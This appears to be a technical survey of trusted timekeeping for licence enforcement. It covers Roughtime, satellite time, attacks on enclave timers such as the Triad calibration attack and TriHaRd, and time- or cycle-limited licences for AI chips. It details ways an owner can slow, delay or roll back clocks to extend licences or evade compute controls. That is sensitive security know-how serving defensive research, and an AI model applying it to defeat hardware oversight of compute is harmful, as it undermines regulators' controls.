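The signed time consists of a midpoint M and a radius R, both in whole seconds. M is the server's time when it processed the request, and the server guarantees that the true time was then between M − R and M + R. R cannot be zero, and Ladd and Dansarie recommend at least 3 seconds for servers without information about leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to official time.

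The server signs the time with a temporary key, so that the operator can keep the long-term key away from machines on the public internet. The long-term key signs only a statement that the temporary key is valid between two dates. The device has to make four checks:

- the long-term key signed the statement;
- M is between the statement's two dates;
- the device's own request leads to the signed root;
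- the temporary key signed the reply.

A thief who copies a temporary key can sign false times only if they fall within the key's validity period, but can keep signing them after the key expires. A device that doesn't already know the date can't tell that such a reply is out of date, which is a good reason to ask several servers.

Roughtime servers should deliberately spoil a fraction of their replies, for example by combining a wrong time with an invalid signature, so that a device that skips the signature check soon shows a wrong time. Roughtime also has no error messages, because an attacker on the network can use NTP's unsigned error messages to make a device give up on authentication. Meta's NTS servers leave out a similar message for much the same reason.

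### Proving that a server sent the wrong time

A reply can pass all four checks and still contain a wrong time. To detect this, the device picks at least three servers at random, queries them one after another, and then repeats the sequence in the same order. Only the first nonce is purely random. The device computes each later one by hashing the whole previous reply with a new random value:

nonce₂ = H(reply₁, random₂)

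Nobody could have computed the second nonce before the first reply existed, so the second reply must be later than the first. For every reply i that came before a reply j, the device checks that

Mᵢ − Rᵢ ≤ Mⱼ + Rⱼ

The earliest possible time of the earlier reply must not be after the latest possible time of the later one. Correct servers always pass this test, however long the messages are delayed, because a delay cannot change the order of the replies. A failure therefore means that at least one server signed a wrong time.

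Suppose a device queries servers A, B and C at one-second intervals from noon. Each server uses a radius of 3 seconds, and C's clock is an hour fast.

| Reply | Server | True time | Signed midpoint | Earliest possible time | Latest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 | 11:59:57 | 12:00:03 |
| 2 | B | 12:00:01 | 12:00:01 | 11:59:58 | 12:00:04 |
| 3 | C | 12:00:02 | 13:00:02 | 12:59:59 | 13:00:05 |
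| 4 | A | 12:00:03 | 12:00:03 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:06 |
| 5 | B | 12:00:04 | 12:00:04 | 12:00:01 | 12:00:07 |
| 6 | C | 12:00:05 | 13:00:05 | 13:00:02 | 13:00:08 |

The first three replies pass every test, since an hour could really have gone by between B's reply and C's. Reply 4 contradicts C's reply. C signed that the time was at least 12:59:59, but A, answering afterwards, signed that it was at most 12:00:06. Reply 5 contradicts C's reply in the same way. The device would have missed the error without the second round.

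The device can then send a report containing the requests, the replies, the public keys and the random values. Anyone can recompute the nonces and confirm both the order and the contradiction without trusting the device. The report does not prove that C is at fault, because A and B could both be an hour slow. A reviewer needs other evidence to rule that out, such as a reliable clock consulted at the time.

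These tests miss small errors. In this example, C's clock could be up to seven seconds wrong and still pass. A server could also avoid contradictions by signing a very large radius, so a device should limit the radius it accepts.

### The server list and the first start

Ladd and Dansarie define a common file format for server lists. Each entry gives a server's name, protocol version, public key and network addresses. The file may also include web addresses for downloading updated lists and reporting wrong times. A device needs at least three working servers run by different parties.

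The specification leaves open who maintains the list and who decides whether to remove a server, although it describes these tasks as essential for security. It mentions one simple option, an online forum where human observers judge the reports. If the owner of a licensed chip could edit the list, they could add servers that sign any date, so the chip's maker would have to protect the list, or the key that authorises updates to it, from the owner's software.

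The list also has to stay usable over time, because a chip may spend years in storage while operators shut down servers or replace their keys. A longer list gives the chip a better chance of finding enough servers that still work. Version 1 of Roughtime uses a signature scheme that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break, so a maker would need some way to replace the scheme in chips already in use.

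A device that starts without a date needs the list, a source of random numbers and a counter to measure how long it waits. It compares the temporary key's two dates with the signed midpoint rather than with its own clock, which avoids the circular problem of NTS. Once several servers agree on the time, the device can check an NTS server's certificate and use NTS for more precise time.

The Roughtime result remains useful as a check on NTP. If it was uncertain by σ seconds and the clock's skew never exceeds φ, the uncertainty D seconds later is

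σ + φD

For σ = 3 seconds and φ = 100 ppm, that is 11.6 seconds after a day and 262 seconds after thirty days. The device can reject any NTP result outside this range, which limits how far a dishonest server can move the clock.

A chip can get authenticated time over an untrusted network connection because its protected part can create the nonces and check the signatures while the owner's software passes the messages along. The owner can still block or delay a reply. Suppose the chip sends a request on Monday, and the owner stops the chip's counter and delivers the reply on Friday. The chip then sets its clock to Monday and could run past a Wednesday deadline until it next obtains the time.

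The reply does set a lower limit on the true time, M − R, that does not depend on the chip's clock, so the owner cannot use a reply from before the nonce existed to set the chip back to an older date. A maker can also program the chip to stop after a set period without fresh time. But that would also stop an honest customer's chip during a long network failure, and it fails if the owner can slow the counter that measures the period.

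### What an accuracy of seconds is good for

Certificates and licences usually run for days or months, so an error of a few seconds makes little difference. McDonald (2026) describes about ±10 seconds as good enough for checking certificates in *Document Action*, a message forwarding news of Roughtime's approval to a printing standards group.

Measuring skew is much more demanding. If R is 3 seconds, two readings can be wrong by 3 seconds in opposite directions, so the measured rate over an interval T can be wrong by 6/T. Over one day that is 69 ppm, more than three times the manufacturing tolerance of an ordinary watch crystal. The readings have to be 69 days apart to bring the possible error down to 1 ppm.

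An NTP exchange with a 40-millisecond round trip gives a time that is wrong by at most 20 milliseconds, so two readings only about 11 hours apart can measure clock skew to the same precision, one part per million. The error is usually smaller, because the two readings are seldom wrong by the maximum in opposite directions. But an owner who controls the network delays can cause that worst case deliberately.

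### Roughtime's standing

The IESG, which approves the IETF's documents, approved Roughtime as an Experimental RFC on 17 March 2026. An Experimental RFC describes a protocol for trial use and is not an internet standard. Ladd and Dansarie want the trials to show whether people can maintain the server lists and deal with reports of wrong times. IANA's *Roughtime* (2026), the official registry of the protocol's version numbers, dates from 27 March and lists version 1.

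It is unclear whether the RFC has since been published, and no number is confirmed. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), the document was still with the RFC Editor on 21 July. No announcement of it appeared on the IETF's mailing list for time protocols between then and 1 October, or on the general announcement list from 5 to 18 November. By 18 November, however, the draft was missing from the IETF's directory of current drafts, which would fit publication in October or early November.

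The software is also still in development. Dansarie (2024), in *Roughtime hackathon @ IETF 121 in November*, counted about four server implementations. In the tests described in the IETF minutes, few implementations supported TCP, one of the two ways to carry the messages, and those built to different drafts had trouble working together.

Cloudflare opened a public Roughtime server in 2018, and McDonald describes Roughtime as already widely deployed by cloud and content-delivery companies, without naming any. But a chip maker would need at least three independent operators willing to keep their servers and long-term keys in service for as long as the chips are in use.

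### Signed time from satellites

Satellites provide time without a network connection. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, broadcasts its navigation data with a code computed from a secret key, and releases the key later. The receiver stores the data and the code, checks them when the key arrives, and confirms that the key belongs to a series that Galileo's operator has signed. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid codes, so the receiver needs its own roughly correct clock to confirm that the data arrived before the key's release. Ardizzon and colleagues give the largest permitted error as 165 seconds and consider a recording device for lorries that may go two years between calibrations. Staying within 165 seconds for two years requires an average skew below 2.6 ppm. A plain crystal may exceed this unless somebody has measured and corrected its manufacturing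 error.

Even with a good clock, the receiver can authenticate only the signal's content, not its time of arrival. Someone near the antenna can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly late. If the delay is within the receiver's tolerance, its clock will fall behind by the same amount. An accelerator in a data centre would probably need a cable to an antenna on the roof, and the accelerator's owner would control both.

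## Attacks on the timers that enclaves rely on

When a program runs in an enclave, the processor stops the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's owner from reading or changing the program's memory, but it does not protect the time the program uses to check an expiry date. Most of the research concerns Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect individual programs on ordinary Intel processors. The experiments therefore apply most directly to a licence check that runs on the server holding an accelerator. They apply to a check inside the accelerator only if the server can interfere with it in the same ways.

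### What the host controls

An enclave can measure an interval from two readings of the timestamp counter, but first-generation SGX enclaves could not read the counter themselves. They had to request the value from software outside the enclave, which could return any number. Second-generation enclaves can read it directly, but a hypervisor can still alter the result. Processors have an offset and a multiplier for this purpose, which let a hypervisor give each virtual machine a counter of its own. If the real counter holds N, the enclave reads

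N′ = kN + b

Changing b makes the time jump, and changing k makes it run faster or slower. With k = 0.5, a thirty-day licence lasts sixty days. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that modern processors stop the operating system from writing to the counter itself but still let it write to the offset register.

The host can change these settings only while the enclave is not running (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*). Timer readings from one uninterrupted run are therefore consistent with each other. However, the operating system controls when the enclave runs and can interrupt it at any moment. When the enclave resumes, it has no reliable way to tell how long it was paused.

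Interrupting an enclave can do damage even if every time reading is correct. For example, an enclave might read the time at 11:59 and confirm that a licence is valid until noon. If the host then suspends the enclave and resumes it a week later, the enclave will start a job that the licence no longer covers. The host also carries the enclave's network messages, so it can delay a time server's replies.

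The host can also refuse to run the enclave. Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues (2025), in *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX*, note that most protected environments on servers do not guarantee that the code inside them will run. Researchers therefore usually assume that the host wants the enclave to keep working. This assumption fits a customer who wants to keep using a chip after its licence has expired, but not an owner who doesn't mind the chip appearing to be offline.

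### Intel's withdrawn clock and the levels of time

Intel used to offer enclaves a trusted clock through the function sgx_get_trusted_time. According to *T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023), the enclave contacted a second, Intel-supplied enclave, which fetched the time from the Management Engine, a separate controller on the same machine. The two enclaves authenticated each other, so the host could not forge a reading. But their messages passed through the operating system, which could delay them.

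Intel removed the function from its Linux development kit in 2020. Hamidy and colleagues found no official reason, but suggest a licensing problem with the Management Engine's Linux driver, or Intel's decision to aim SGX at servers, which do not use that engine. Intel now states that an enclave on a Linux server cannot get trusted time through SGX's own functions. It advises developers to call an external time source through the untrusted part of their application, which again places the host between the enclave and the time source.

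Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) sorted the kinds of time available to an enclave into five levels. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, describe four of them:

- T1 is a value that only ever increases.
- T2 is the time from a trustworthy remote clock whose messages the host can intercept, delay or replay.
- T3 is local time that the host can delay only by interrupting the enclave.
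- T4 is trusted time that the host can neither interrupt nor delay.

Alder and colleagues conclude that not every application needs accurate real-world time. For instance, a licence for a fixed number of runs needs only a count that never decreases. An expiry date needs more than a count, and T2 time is enough only if the enclave can limit the delay.

### Timers made from instructions

Before enclaves could read the timestamp counter, developers built clocks out of ordinary program instructions. One thread runs a loop and adds to a shared variable each time round, and other threads read the variable to get the time. If the variable increases from V₁ to V₂ and each step stands for I seconds, the elapsed time is

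I × (V₂ − V₁)

The developer has to measure I in advance, and the clock is accurate only if the loop keeps running at the same speed.

In *Aion Attacks*, Huang, Xu and colleagues tested a timer of this type that already had a defence against interruptions. The timer's loop ran inside a hardware transaction, a block of instructions that the processor cancels if anything interrupts it. The update of the shared variable had to stay outside the transaction, because each read by another thread would have cancelled the transaction. The loop waited for a random time before each update to stop an attacker from interrupting the timer at that moment.

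The attacks slowed the loop down without interrupting it. Designers of earlier defences had assumed that a host could slow a processor only to its lowest normal frequency. On one Intel chip, that meant a drop from a maximum of 3.4 GHz to 0.8 GHz, a factor of 4.25. Huang and colleagues found that they could slow the processor much further by writing to a register used by its overheating protection. The core then sat idle part of the time, even though it was not hot, and ran as slowly as it would at about 100 MHz. This attack requires administrator privileges, which the owner of a machine has.

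The second attack uses the cache, the fast memory inside the processor. The attacker's threads repeatedly read addresses that compete with the shared variable for the same cache space. This pushes the variable out to main memory, where each access takes about 150 cycles instead of about ten. A program can do this without special privileges.

The overheating attack slowed the timer by a factor of 37 to 39, and the cache attack by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Together they slowed it by a factor of up to 202, enough to make an hour appear to last less than 18 seconds.

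Developers used these timers mainly to detect spying, rather than to enforce dates. A spy program that steals an encryption key by watching the cache has to interrupt its victim unusually often, so a defence can count the interruptions per unit of time. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this defence caught about 95% of key-stealing attempts with a threshold of 80 interruptions. When the researchers also slowed the timer, it caught only 1 or 2%. Halving the threshold raised the detection rate to 15 to 19%, but produced false alarms in 40 to 46% of innocent runs.

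Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a secure timer purely in software unless the application can tolerate a slowdown of about 200 times. Their argument depends on the enclave having no hardware clock to compare the timing loop with. An enclave that can read the timestamp counter has such a clock, although the host may have altered it.

### Time from a TPM

T3E, a system by Hamidy and colleagues, gets the time from the machine's TPM. At set-up, the enclave obtains the date from an outside authority and a signed reading from the TPM, and stores the difference between them. It then periodically requests a new signed reading, checks the signature and a nonce, and adds the stored difference. The host cannot forge or replay the readings.

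The host can still deliver signed readings late, so T3E limits how many times an application may use each one. When the application reaches the limit, it has to wait for the next reading. Hamidy and colleagues calculate the limit by dividing the average interval between readings by the average time the application takes for one operation. On their three machines, a signed reading took between 30 and 402 milliseconds on average. If readings arrive every 280 milliseconds and each operation takes 7, the limit is 40. A host that withholds the next reading will stop the application after at most 40 more operations, or about a quarter of a second, and users will probably notice that it has stopped.

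This works only for a busy application. A program with the same limit that checks a licence once an hour can use a single reading for 40 hours. Setting the limit to one forces the program to get a new reading for each check, but the host can delay that reading too. Hamidy and colleagues accept that T3E may not be ideal for applications that seldom need the time. Fernandez and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that the error is unbounded if the application never gives up waiting.

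The owner can also adjust the rate of the TPM's clock, as the TPM specification allows. T3E may be able to detect that readings arrive at unusual intervals and synchronise again, but it needs another measure of time to do so. Nasrullah and Anwar add that both T3E and TimeSeal, an earlier system built on Intel's withdrawn function, require any code that needs trusted time to run inside the enclave. Adding code to an enclave makes it more likely to have a flaw that an attacker can use.

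### How Triad works

Triad uses several enclaves that cover for each other when interrupted. Fernandez and colleagues designed it as a group of three enclaves on different machines in a local network, with a time server outside the group. They assumed that an attacker might control the operating system on every machine.

Each enclave has a thread that reads the timestamp counter many times per millisecond and stores the latest time. To detect a change in the counter's rate, the enclave also counts how many additions the processor performs while the counter measures 2 milliseconds. If this count differs by more than 5% from the one recorded at set-up, the enclave shuts down and has to calibrate its clock again.

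The threshold is much wider than it needs to be for accuracy. Bettinger and colleagues repeated the measurement over about 5 milliseconds and counted some 632,000 instructions. The count usually varied by about three, or 5 ppm. A host could slow the counter by 4% and pass the original test, even though the change would be clear from the instruction count.

The test also requires the processor to run at a fixed frequency. If a host slows the counter and the processor core in the same proportion, their ratio stays the same. Fernandez and colleagues proposed measuring the speed of main memory as well, because software cannot control it, but they left evaluating this check for later.

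The next step is to detect interruptions. SGX sets a flag when something forces the processor out of an enclave, and Triad checks this flag between readings. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer extension that makes this easier, designed to counter attackers who interrupt an enclave after every instruction to spy on it. The enclave can register its own code for the processor to run after each interruption, before the enclave's normal work resumes. This reveals that the enclave was interrupted, but not for how long.

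Triad therefore treats the stored time as unreliable, or "tainted", after every interruption. The enclave stops answering requests and asks the other two enclaves in turn for the time. An enclave whose own time is untainted replies with that time. If the reply is later than the stored time, the first enclave adopts it. If the reply is earlier, the first enclave keeps its own time and adds the smallest possible unit, so that its clock never runs backwards. Before it answers any requests, it checks that nothing has interrupted it again.

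The three enclaves contact the time server only if all of them are tainted at once. This saves a lot of waiting, because a public Roughtime server took about 143 milliseconds to reply. A reading from a peer had an error of about 0.07 milliseconds. In a 500-second test, the enclaves took the time from each other about 1,700 times and from the server once.

Triad is more accurate when enclaves run for long stretches without interruption, so Fernandez and colleagues changed the Linux kernel to interrupt them less often. An enclave took about 4 seconds to reach a thousand interruptions with the standard settings and more than ten minutes with the new ones, although even then no uninterrupted stretch lasted longer than about 1.6 seconds.

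### The calibration attack

An enclave also needs to know the counter's frequency, which Triad measures by having the time server wait a set time before replying. The exchange has to fit between two interruptions, so the wait can last only about a second.

Fernandez and colleagues did not publish their code or specify every detail of the calibration. Bettinger and colleagues wrote a public version in which the server replies to some requests immediately and to others after one second. The enclave fits a straight line through the results, and the slope gives the frequency. With one exchange of each type, the slope is the difference between the two counts. Ordinary travel time cancels out of this difference, but an extra delay on only one exchange does not.

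Take a counter that runs at 2,900 MHz and a network with a round trip of 30 milliseconds:

| Case | Count, immediate reply | Count, reply after one second | Computed frequency | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added delay | 87 million | 2,987 million | 2,900 MHz | None |
| One-second reply held back 100 ms | 87 million | 3,277 million | 3,190 MHz | Loses 91 ms per second |
| Immediate reply held back 100 ms | 377 million | 2,987 million | 2,610 MHz | Gains 111 ms per second |

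In the second case, the enclave adds a second to its clock every 3,190 million counts, but the counter makes only 2,900 million counts in a real second. The clock therefore advances by 2,900/3,190 = 0.909 seconds per real second, which makes it about 9% slow. If nothing corrected it, a thirty-day licence would last 33 days. In general, delaying an exchange of w seconds by d seconds gives a skew of −d/(w + d).

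The experiments closely matched this calculation. Delaying the one-second replies made the enclave compute a frequency of 3,191 MHz, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds per second. Delaying the immediate replies made it compute 2,610 MHz, and its clock gained 113 milliseconds per second.

Encryption does not prevent the attack, because the host can infer how long the server was asked to wait from how long the reply takes to arrive. Counting instructions does not help either, because the host does not alter the counter. The error arises when the enclave divides a correct count by the wrong number.

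A slow clock should catch up whenever an interruption makes the enclave consult its peers. When Bettinger and colleagues interrupted the slow enclave often, it never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind. But the host controls how often interruptions happen. When the researchers reserved a processor core for the enclave, most interruptions came 5.4 minutes apart. A clock that loses 91 milliseconds per second can fall almost 30 seconds behind in that time. Reserving a core also improves the service, because the enclave spends less time waiting for its peers.

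Fernandez and colleagues had considered only attackers who add interruptions, not those who remove them. They classed Triad as T3, meaning that a host has to interrupt the enclave to delay its time. The calibration attack is a counterexample, because the host delays one network message at the start and then does not interrupt the enclave. The attack also casts doubt on whether the 1.6-second limit protects against longer delays, since the longest uninterrupted stretch depends on how the host configures the machine.

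### How one fast clock misleads the others

A fast clock does more harm than a slow one in Triad because a tainted enclave adopts a peer's time if it is later than its own. Suppose the clocks of enclaves A, B and C show the same time at noon, and C's clock gains 111 milliseconds per second. Ten seconds later, C is 1.11 seconds ahead. An ordinary interruption then taints A, which requests the time from C. C's time is later, so A adopts it and jumps forward by 1.11 seconds. When B is next tainted, it may request the time from A and make the same jump without contacting C.

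Between interruptions, A and B run at their own correct rates while C moves further ahead, so A and B jump forward again the next time they consult C. The time server could correct the three nodes, but they contact it only if all three are tainted at the same time.

Bettinger and colleagues saw this happen in one test. For the first 104 seconds, the two honest enclaves were rarely interrupted and kept good time. When interruptions became frequent, both started to follow the fast clock, beginning with a jump of about 35 milliseconds.

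Under this rule, an enclave keeps its local time when a reply is earlier and adopts the reply when it is later, so the fastest clock can pull the others forward. Fernandez and colleagues had chosen the rule partly to stop the clocks from creeping forward together. They reasoned that an enclave that instead rejected every earlier time would keep looking for a later one.

A customer would gain little by making their own licence clock run fast, but could use the attack to make other customers' licences expire early. The attack would also make clock readings unreliable evidence for a verifier, because an honest machine's readings would contain repeated forward jumps that look like tampering by its owner.

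Even without an attack, Triad's calibration error hides the skew of the machine's crystal. In two tests, the public version's clocks ran 110 to 210 ppm fast because an exchange of about a second is too short to measure the frequency well. That is several times the 20 ppm manufacturing tolerance of an ordinary watch crystal, so any skew a verifier measured from these timestamps would mostly come from the calibration error.

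### TriHaRd's answer

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the protocol to prevent these attacks. It first measures the counter's frequency over a much longer interval, for example 100 seconds, so that a delay of 100 milliseconds changes the result by only 0.1% instead of 10%. The enclave then contacts the time server about once a minute and corrects its clock in small steps. With exchanges 64 seconds apart and a permitted skew of 15 ppm, the clock may differ from the server's by at most 960 microseconds.

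TriHaRd also stops the host from blocking checks. If nothing interrupts the enclave for 1.5 seconds, the enclave taints its own time and has to consult its peers. After a real interruption, the enclave checks that the counter has not gone backwards from the last stored value or jumped ahead of it by more than a set limit (100 microseconds in the tests). A longer gap triggers an alarm, so the host must give the enclave a processor core that is almost free of other work.

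The peers no longer correct each other's clocks, so one fast clock can't make the others wrong through those corrections. They only report whether the clocks agree. In a group of 2f + 1 machines, at most f of them dishonest (one of three, for example), an enclave may give out the time only if its clock agrees with the server's and with those of f peers. A dishonest machine has at most f − 1 dishonest peers, so it always needs the agreement of at least one honest machine.

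Both sides must find that their clocks agree. Otherwise a host could slow its enclave's clock and delay an honest peer's reply until the two appeared to match. Each message has a sequence number, so the host cannot reuse an old reply, and any interruption during the exchange makes the reply invalid. When an application requests the time, the enclave also waits until the stored counter value has increased, to make sure the monitoring thread is running.

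In attack-free tests on a single machine, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference, and their rates were off by at most about 0.3 ppm. The time was available for at least 99.98% of the test. On separate cloud machines, the clocks stayed within a millisecond.

Bettinger and colleagues then attacked one of three enclaves. They made its clock run slow and moved the counter forward just before each check, so the clock looked correct when checked. The largest error they could hide with a single jump was 0.2 MHz on the 2,900 MHz counter, or 69 ppm. In the 1.5 seconds before the enclave taints itself, such a clock loses about 103 microseconds, which is roughly the largest jump that does not cause an alarm.

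The attacked clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, while a similar attack on Triad made a clock lose 93 milliseconds every second. The error did not accumulate, so it would not lengthen a licence by any useful amount. Each jump interrupted the enclave, which could provide the time for only 60% of the test. Several smaller jumps would allow a larger error but reduce availability further. Whenever the attackers tried to run the clock fast, the enclave became unavailable once the clock exceeded the permitted difference.

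The researchers ran these attacks on a single machine with a simulated delay to the time server, and they built the counter jumps into the enclave's code instead of causing them from outside. A real attacker might find the timing harder, or might find a method the researchers did not try.

The bigger problem for licensing is the assumption that most machines are honest. If the same company owns all three servers, it can slow all three clocks together, and the enclaves' clocks will still match. The error can then be detected only by comparing them with the time server, and the company can delay that server's replies, within the usual limit of half the accepted round trip. A licensor could place some of the peers on other parties' machines, but the close agreement that TriHaRd requires works best between machines in the same data centre.

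TriHaRd keeps correcting the clock to match the server, so a verifier who wants to study the crystal's skew also needs the uncorrected counter readings.

### Counters for whole virtual machines

Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the hypervisor. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both can protect the timestamp counter directly, so they do not need a group of peers to detect a false rate.

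With TDX, software inside the virtual machine cannot write to the timestamp counter. If the hypervisor changes the counter's offset while the virtual machine is paused, the processor detects the change and reports an error when the hypervisor tries to resume the virtual machine. AMD's optional Secure TSC feature gives each protected virtual machine a counter that increases steadily even if the hypervisor or another virtual machine changes its own counter.

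The virtual machine still has to get a starting date from a time server, and the host carries those messages too. The host can also pause the virtual machine between reading the time and acting on it. If the counter keeps running during the pause, the virtual machine can measure the delay afterwards, but an SGX enclave with an unprotected counter cannot.

Bettinger and colleagues say the main disadvantage is the size of the protected software. A whole operating system contains far more code than a small enclave, which makes it harder to check for flaws. Nasrullah and Anwar would rather give every program, protected or not, a fixed-rate counter that no software can write to. In their design, a separate processor outside the host's control would synchronise the clock and publish its corrections in registers that the host can read but not change.

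An outside verifier also can't trust a protected counter's readings unless it can trust the signature on them. In a dissertation on attacks against these systems, Wilke describes how an attacker with brief physical access to a server's memory modules can make two addresses refer to the same memory. On SEV-SNP, this bypassed the memory protection and let the attacker forge attestation reports. An owner who can forge reports doesn't need to alter the clock, because a forged report can contain any time. SGX and TDX block this attack with a check when the machine starts.

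TDX contains a defence that depends on elapsed time, and *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) describes how it failed even though the timestamp counter was correct. A hypervisor can spy on a virtual machine by interrupting it after every instruction, so TDX measures how long the virtual machine runs between interruptions and treats very short runs as a sign of attack. The researchers lowered the frequency of the processor core, while the counter kept its fixed rate. A single instruction then took as long as many instructions normally would, so TDX did not flag the runs as suspiciously short. The defence failed because it used elapsed time to judge how many instructions had run, and the host controlled the relation between the two.

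## Attacks on licence timers and on the oscillator itself

A time-limited licence that works offline has to rely on a clock in the customer's possession. In the simplest form, the vendor signs a file containing an expiry date. Each time the program starts, it checks the signature and compares the expiry date with the computer's clock. The customer can't edit the expiry date without invalidating the signature, but can set the clock back. If a licence ends on 30 June, a customer who resets the clock to 1 June before each start can keep using the program for years.

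### Defences in commercial software

The simplest defence is to store the latest time recorded so far and reject anything earlier. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a commercial version. A background program called the License Manager reads the system clock when it starts, normally when the computer boots, and then counts the time itself, so changing the system clock while the program is running has no effect. When the program next starts, it compares the system clock with the last time it stored. If the system clock is more than 24 hours behind, it blocks the time-limited programs until the clock catches up. The 24-hour margin allows for customers in different time zones.

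Like a forward-only register, V-Clock cannot measure how long the computer was off. Before each start, a customer who works eight hours a day could set the clock back to the time of the last shutdown. A thirty-day licence contains 720 hours, so it would last for 90 working days. The 24-hour tolerance may allow even more, because if the License Manager accepts a clock that is 23 hours behind its record, the customer could repeat the same day indefinitely by restarting in time. Thales does not mention a check against this, although the product may have one.

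Without a dongle (a small security device that plugs into the computer), the stored time is on the customer's own hard drive. Signing the record would prevent editing, but the customer could still restore an older, genuine copy of the drive.

The rule can also block honest customers. If somebody restarts the computer with the year set to 2030 by mistake, the License Manager stores that date and blocks the programs once the clock is corrected. The vendor can then send an update that resets V-Clock from the system clock. Thales advises customers to correct the system clock first, because the vendor relies on it for this reset.

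Some of Thales's dongles contain a battery-backed real-time clock, which Thales acknowledges gives more control than V-Clock. When the battery runs out, the dongle stops accepting time-limited licences. A vendor can keep those licences working by configuring the dongle to fall back to V-Clock, but a customer then only has to wait for the battery to run out to get the weaker protection. The vendor cannot disable the fallback after that.

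Media-rights systems such as Microsoft's PlayReady can enforce rental periods for films, and may do so with a secure clock that the player sets from a trusted server. The user cannot choose a false starting date, but can still delay the server's reply. Between contacts with the server, the clock depends on the player's oscillator.

### Licences counted in clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes licences that let an AI chip run for a fixed number of clock cycles, without needing a date. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains the number of cycles, the chip's ID and a serial number. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, checks the file and adds the cycles to an allowance. The firmware then subtracts cycles as the chip runs and halts the chip when none are left.

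Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.5 GHz, it lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days

At 1 GHz the licence would last 11.6 days, but the owner would usually gain nothing, because the chip would do less work each second. A job limited by memory speed is an exception. Halving the processor's clock would slow it by less than half, so the owner would get more work from each licensed cycle.

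An owner might also attempt a rollback, by loading older firmware that has no licence check or by submitting the same licence twice. Chips can reject old firmware by storing a minimum version number that can only increase, and Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 accelerator has memory suitable for this. To prevent reuse, the chip records the serial number of each licence and accepts only higher numbers afterwards. An owner who can write to the memory holding that record can defeat the check by restoring an earlier copy, even if the record is signed.

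Petrie therefore suggests recording licences in fuses, which a chip can blow but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence uses one bit and lasts 7.7 days, 100 bits are enough for about 770 days of continuous use. Restarts shorten this, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off. The regulator could issue larger licences, but would then have to wait longer for a chip to run out.

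| Situation | Cycle budget | Calendar expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner saves up licences | They remain valid until used | They expire on their date |
| Chip is on but idle | The budget falls if the metered clock keeps running | The licence keeps running out |
| Chip loses power | Petrie's design discards the remaining budget | The licence survives, but the chip needs a battery or outside time to know the date |
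| Owner slows all the chip's clocks equally | The licence lasts longer, for about the same total work | The licence lasts longer, for about the same total work |
| Owner slows only the clock that the licence uses | The owner gets extra work | The owner gets extra work |

Saved-up licences matter most in an emergency, when a regulator stops issuing new ones and wants chips to stop soon. An owner with ten of Petrie's example licences in reserve could run a 1.5 GHz chip for another 77 days. Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after the chip has signed a statement that it used the old ones. An expiry date would be more direct but would require a trustworthy calendar clock.

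### What the chip proposals require of a clock

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses such a clock as a way to prevent users from stockpiling licences. A licence could expire on a set date or have to be activated by a set date. The clock would have to keep accurate time and resist attempts to change its value or its rate. The chip could use a protected counter and continuously correct its rate for temperature and pressure. If the sensors gave abnormal readings, the chip might delete its licensing keys.

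Licences alone hardly need temperature correction. An ordinary watch crystal at 85 °C loses about 11 seconds a day, which extends a thirty-day licence by less than six minutes. The sensors would be more useful as an alarm, but the owner might lose a working accelerator if a cooling failure set off a false alarm and the chip deleted its keys.

Keeping the protections powered during shipping and storage is a harder problem. O'Gara and colleagues suggest sealing a battery inside the chip's enclosure. Larger batteries could sit outside it, and if somebody removed one, a smaller battery inside would trigger the tamper response after a delay long enough for maintenance. These are suggestions for research, and their report does not include tests of a working clock.

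*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that needs no calendar. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, and each controls an operation the chip cannot do without. A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. To add to it, the block generates a random nonce and an authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

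The owner cannot stockpile these licences, because each one is valid for only one nonce. But the owner can save a licence's allowance by leaving the chip on and idle, since only operations reduce it. A licence meant for one day of heavy use could therefore remain usable for months.

One variant of the security block does depend on elapsed time. It uses no cryptography, only a long secret shared with the authoriser, and each licence reveals some of the secret's bits. Petrie calculates that after five years an attacker who had kept all the licences would need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake a new one. The block waits one second per guess, so this would take 388 days. Doubling the speed of the block's clock would cut this to 194 days, so the attacker would want a fast clock rather than the slow one licence holders usually want.

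### Heat, light and replacement clocks

An owner can also change the oscillator's rate without touching the software. Heating a crystal gains only minutes a month, but cooling a quartz oscillator with liquid nitrogen can make it unstable or stop it for a time. A clock that depends on the oscillator does not advance while the oscillator is stopped.

Nasrullah and Anwar warn that a laser can change a quartz crystal's frequency by heating it. They cite *Redshift* (Yamashita, Cyr and colleagues, 2022), but its abstract describes attacks on circuits inside a chip, not on quartz. A continuous laser similar to a laser pointer changed how fast signals travelled through the circuits. One target was the ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose frequency depends on how fast a signal goes round it.

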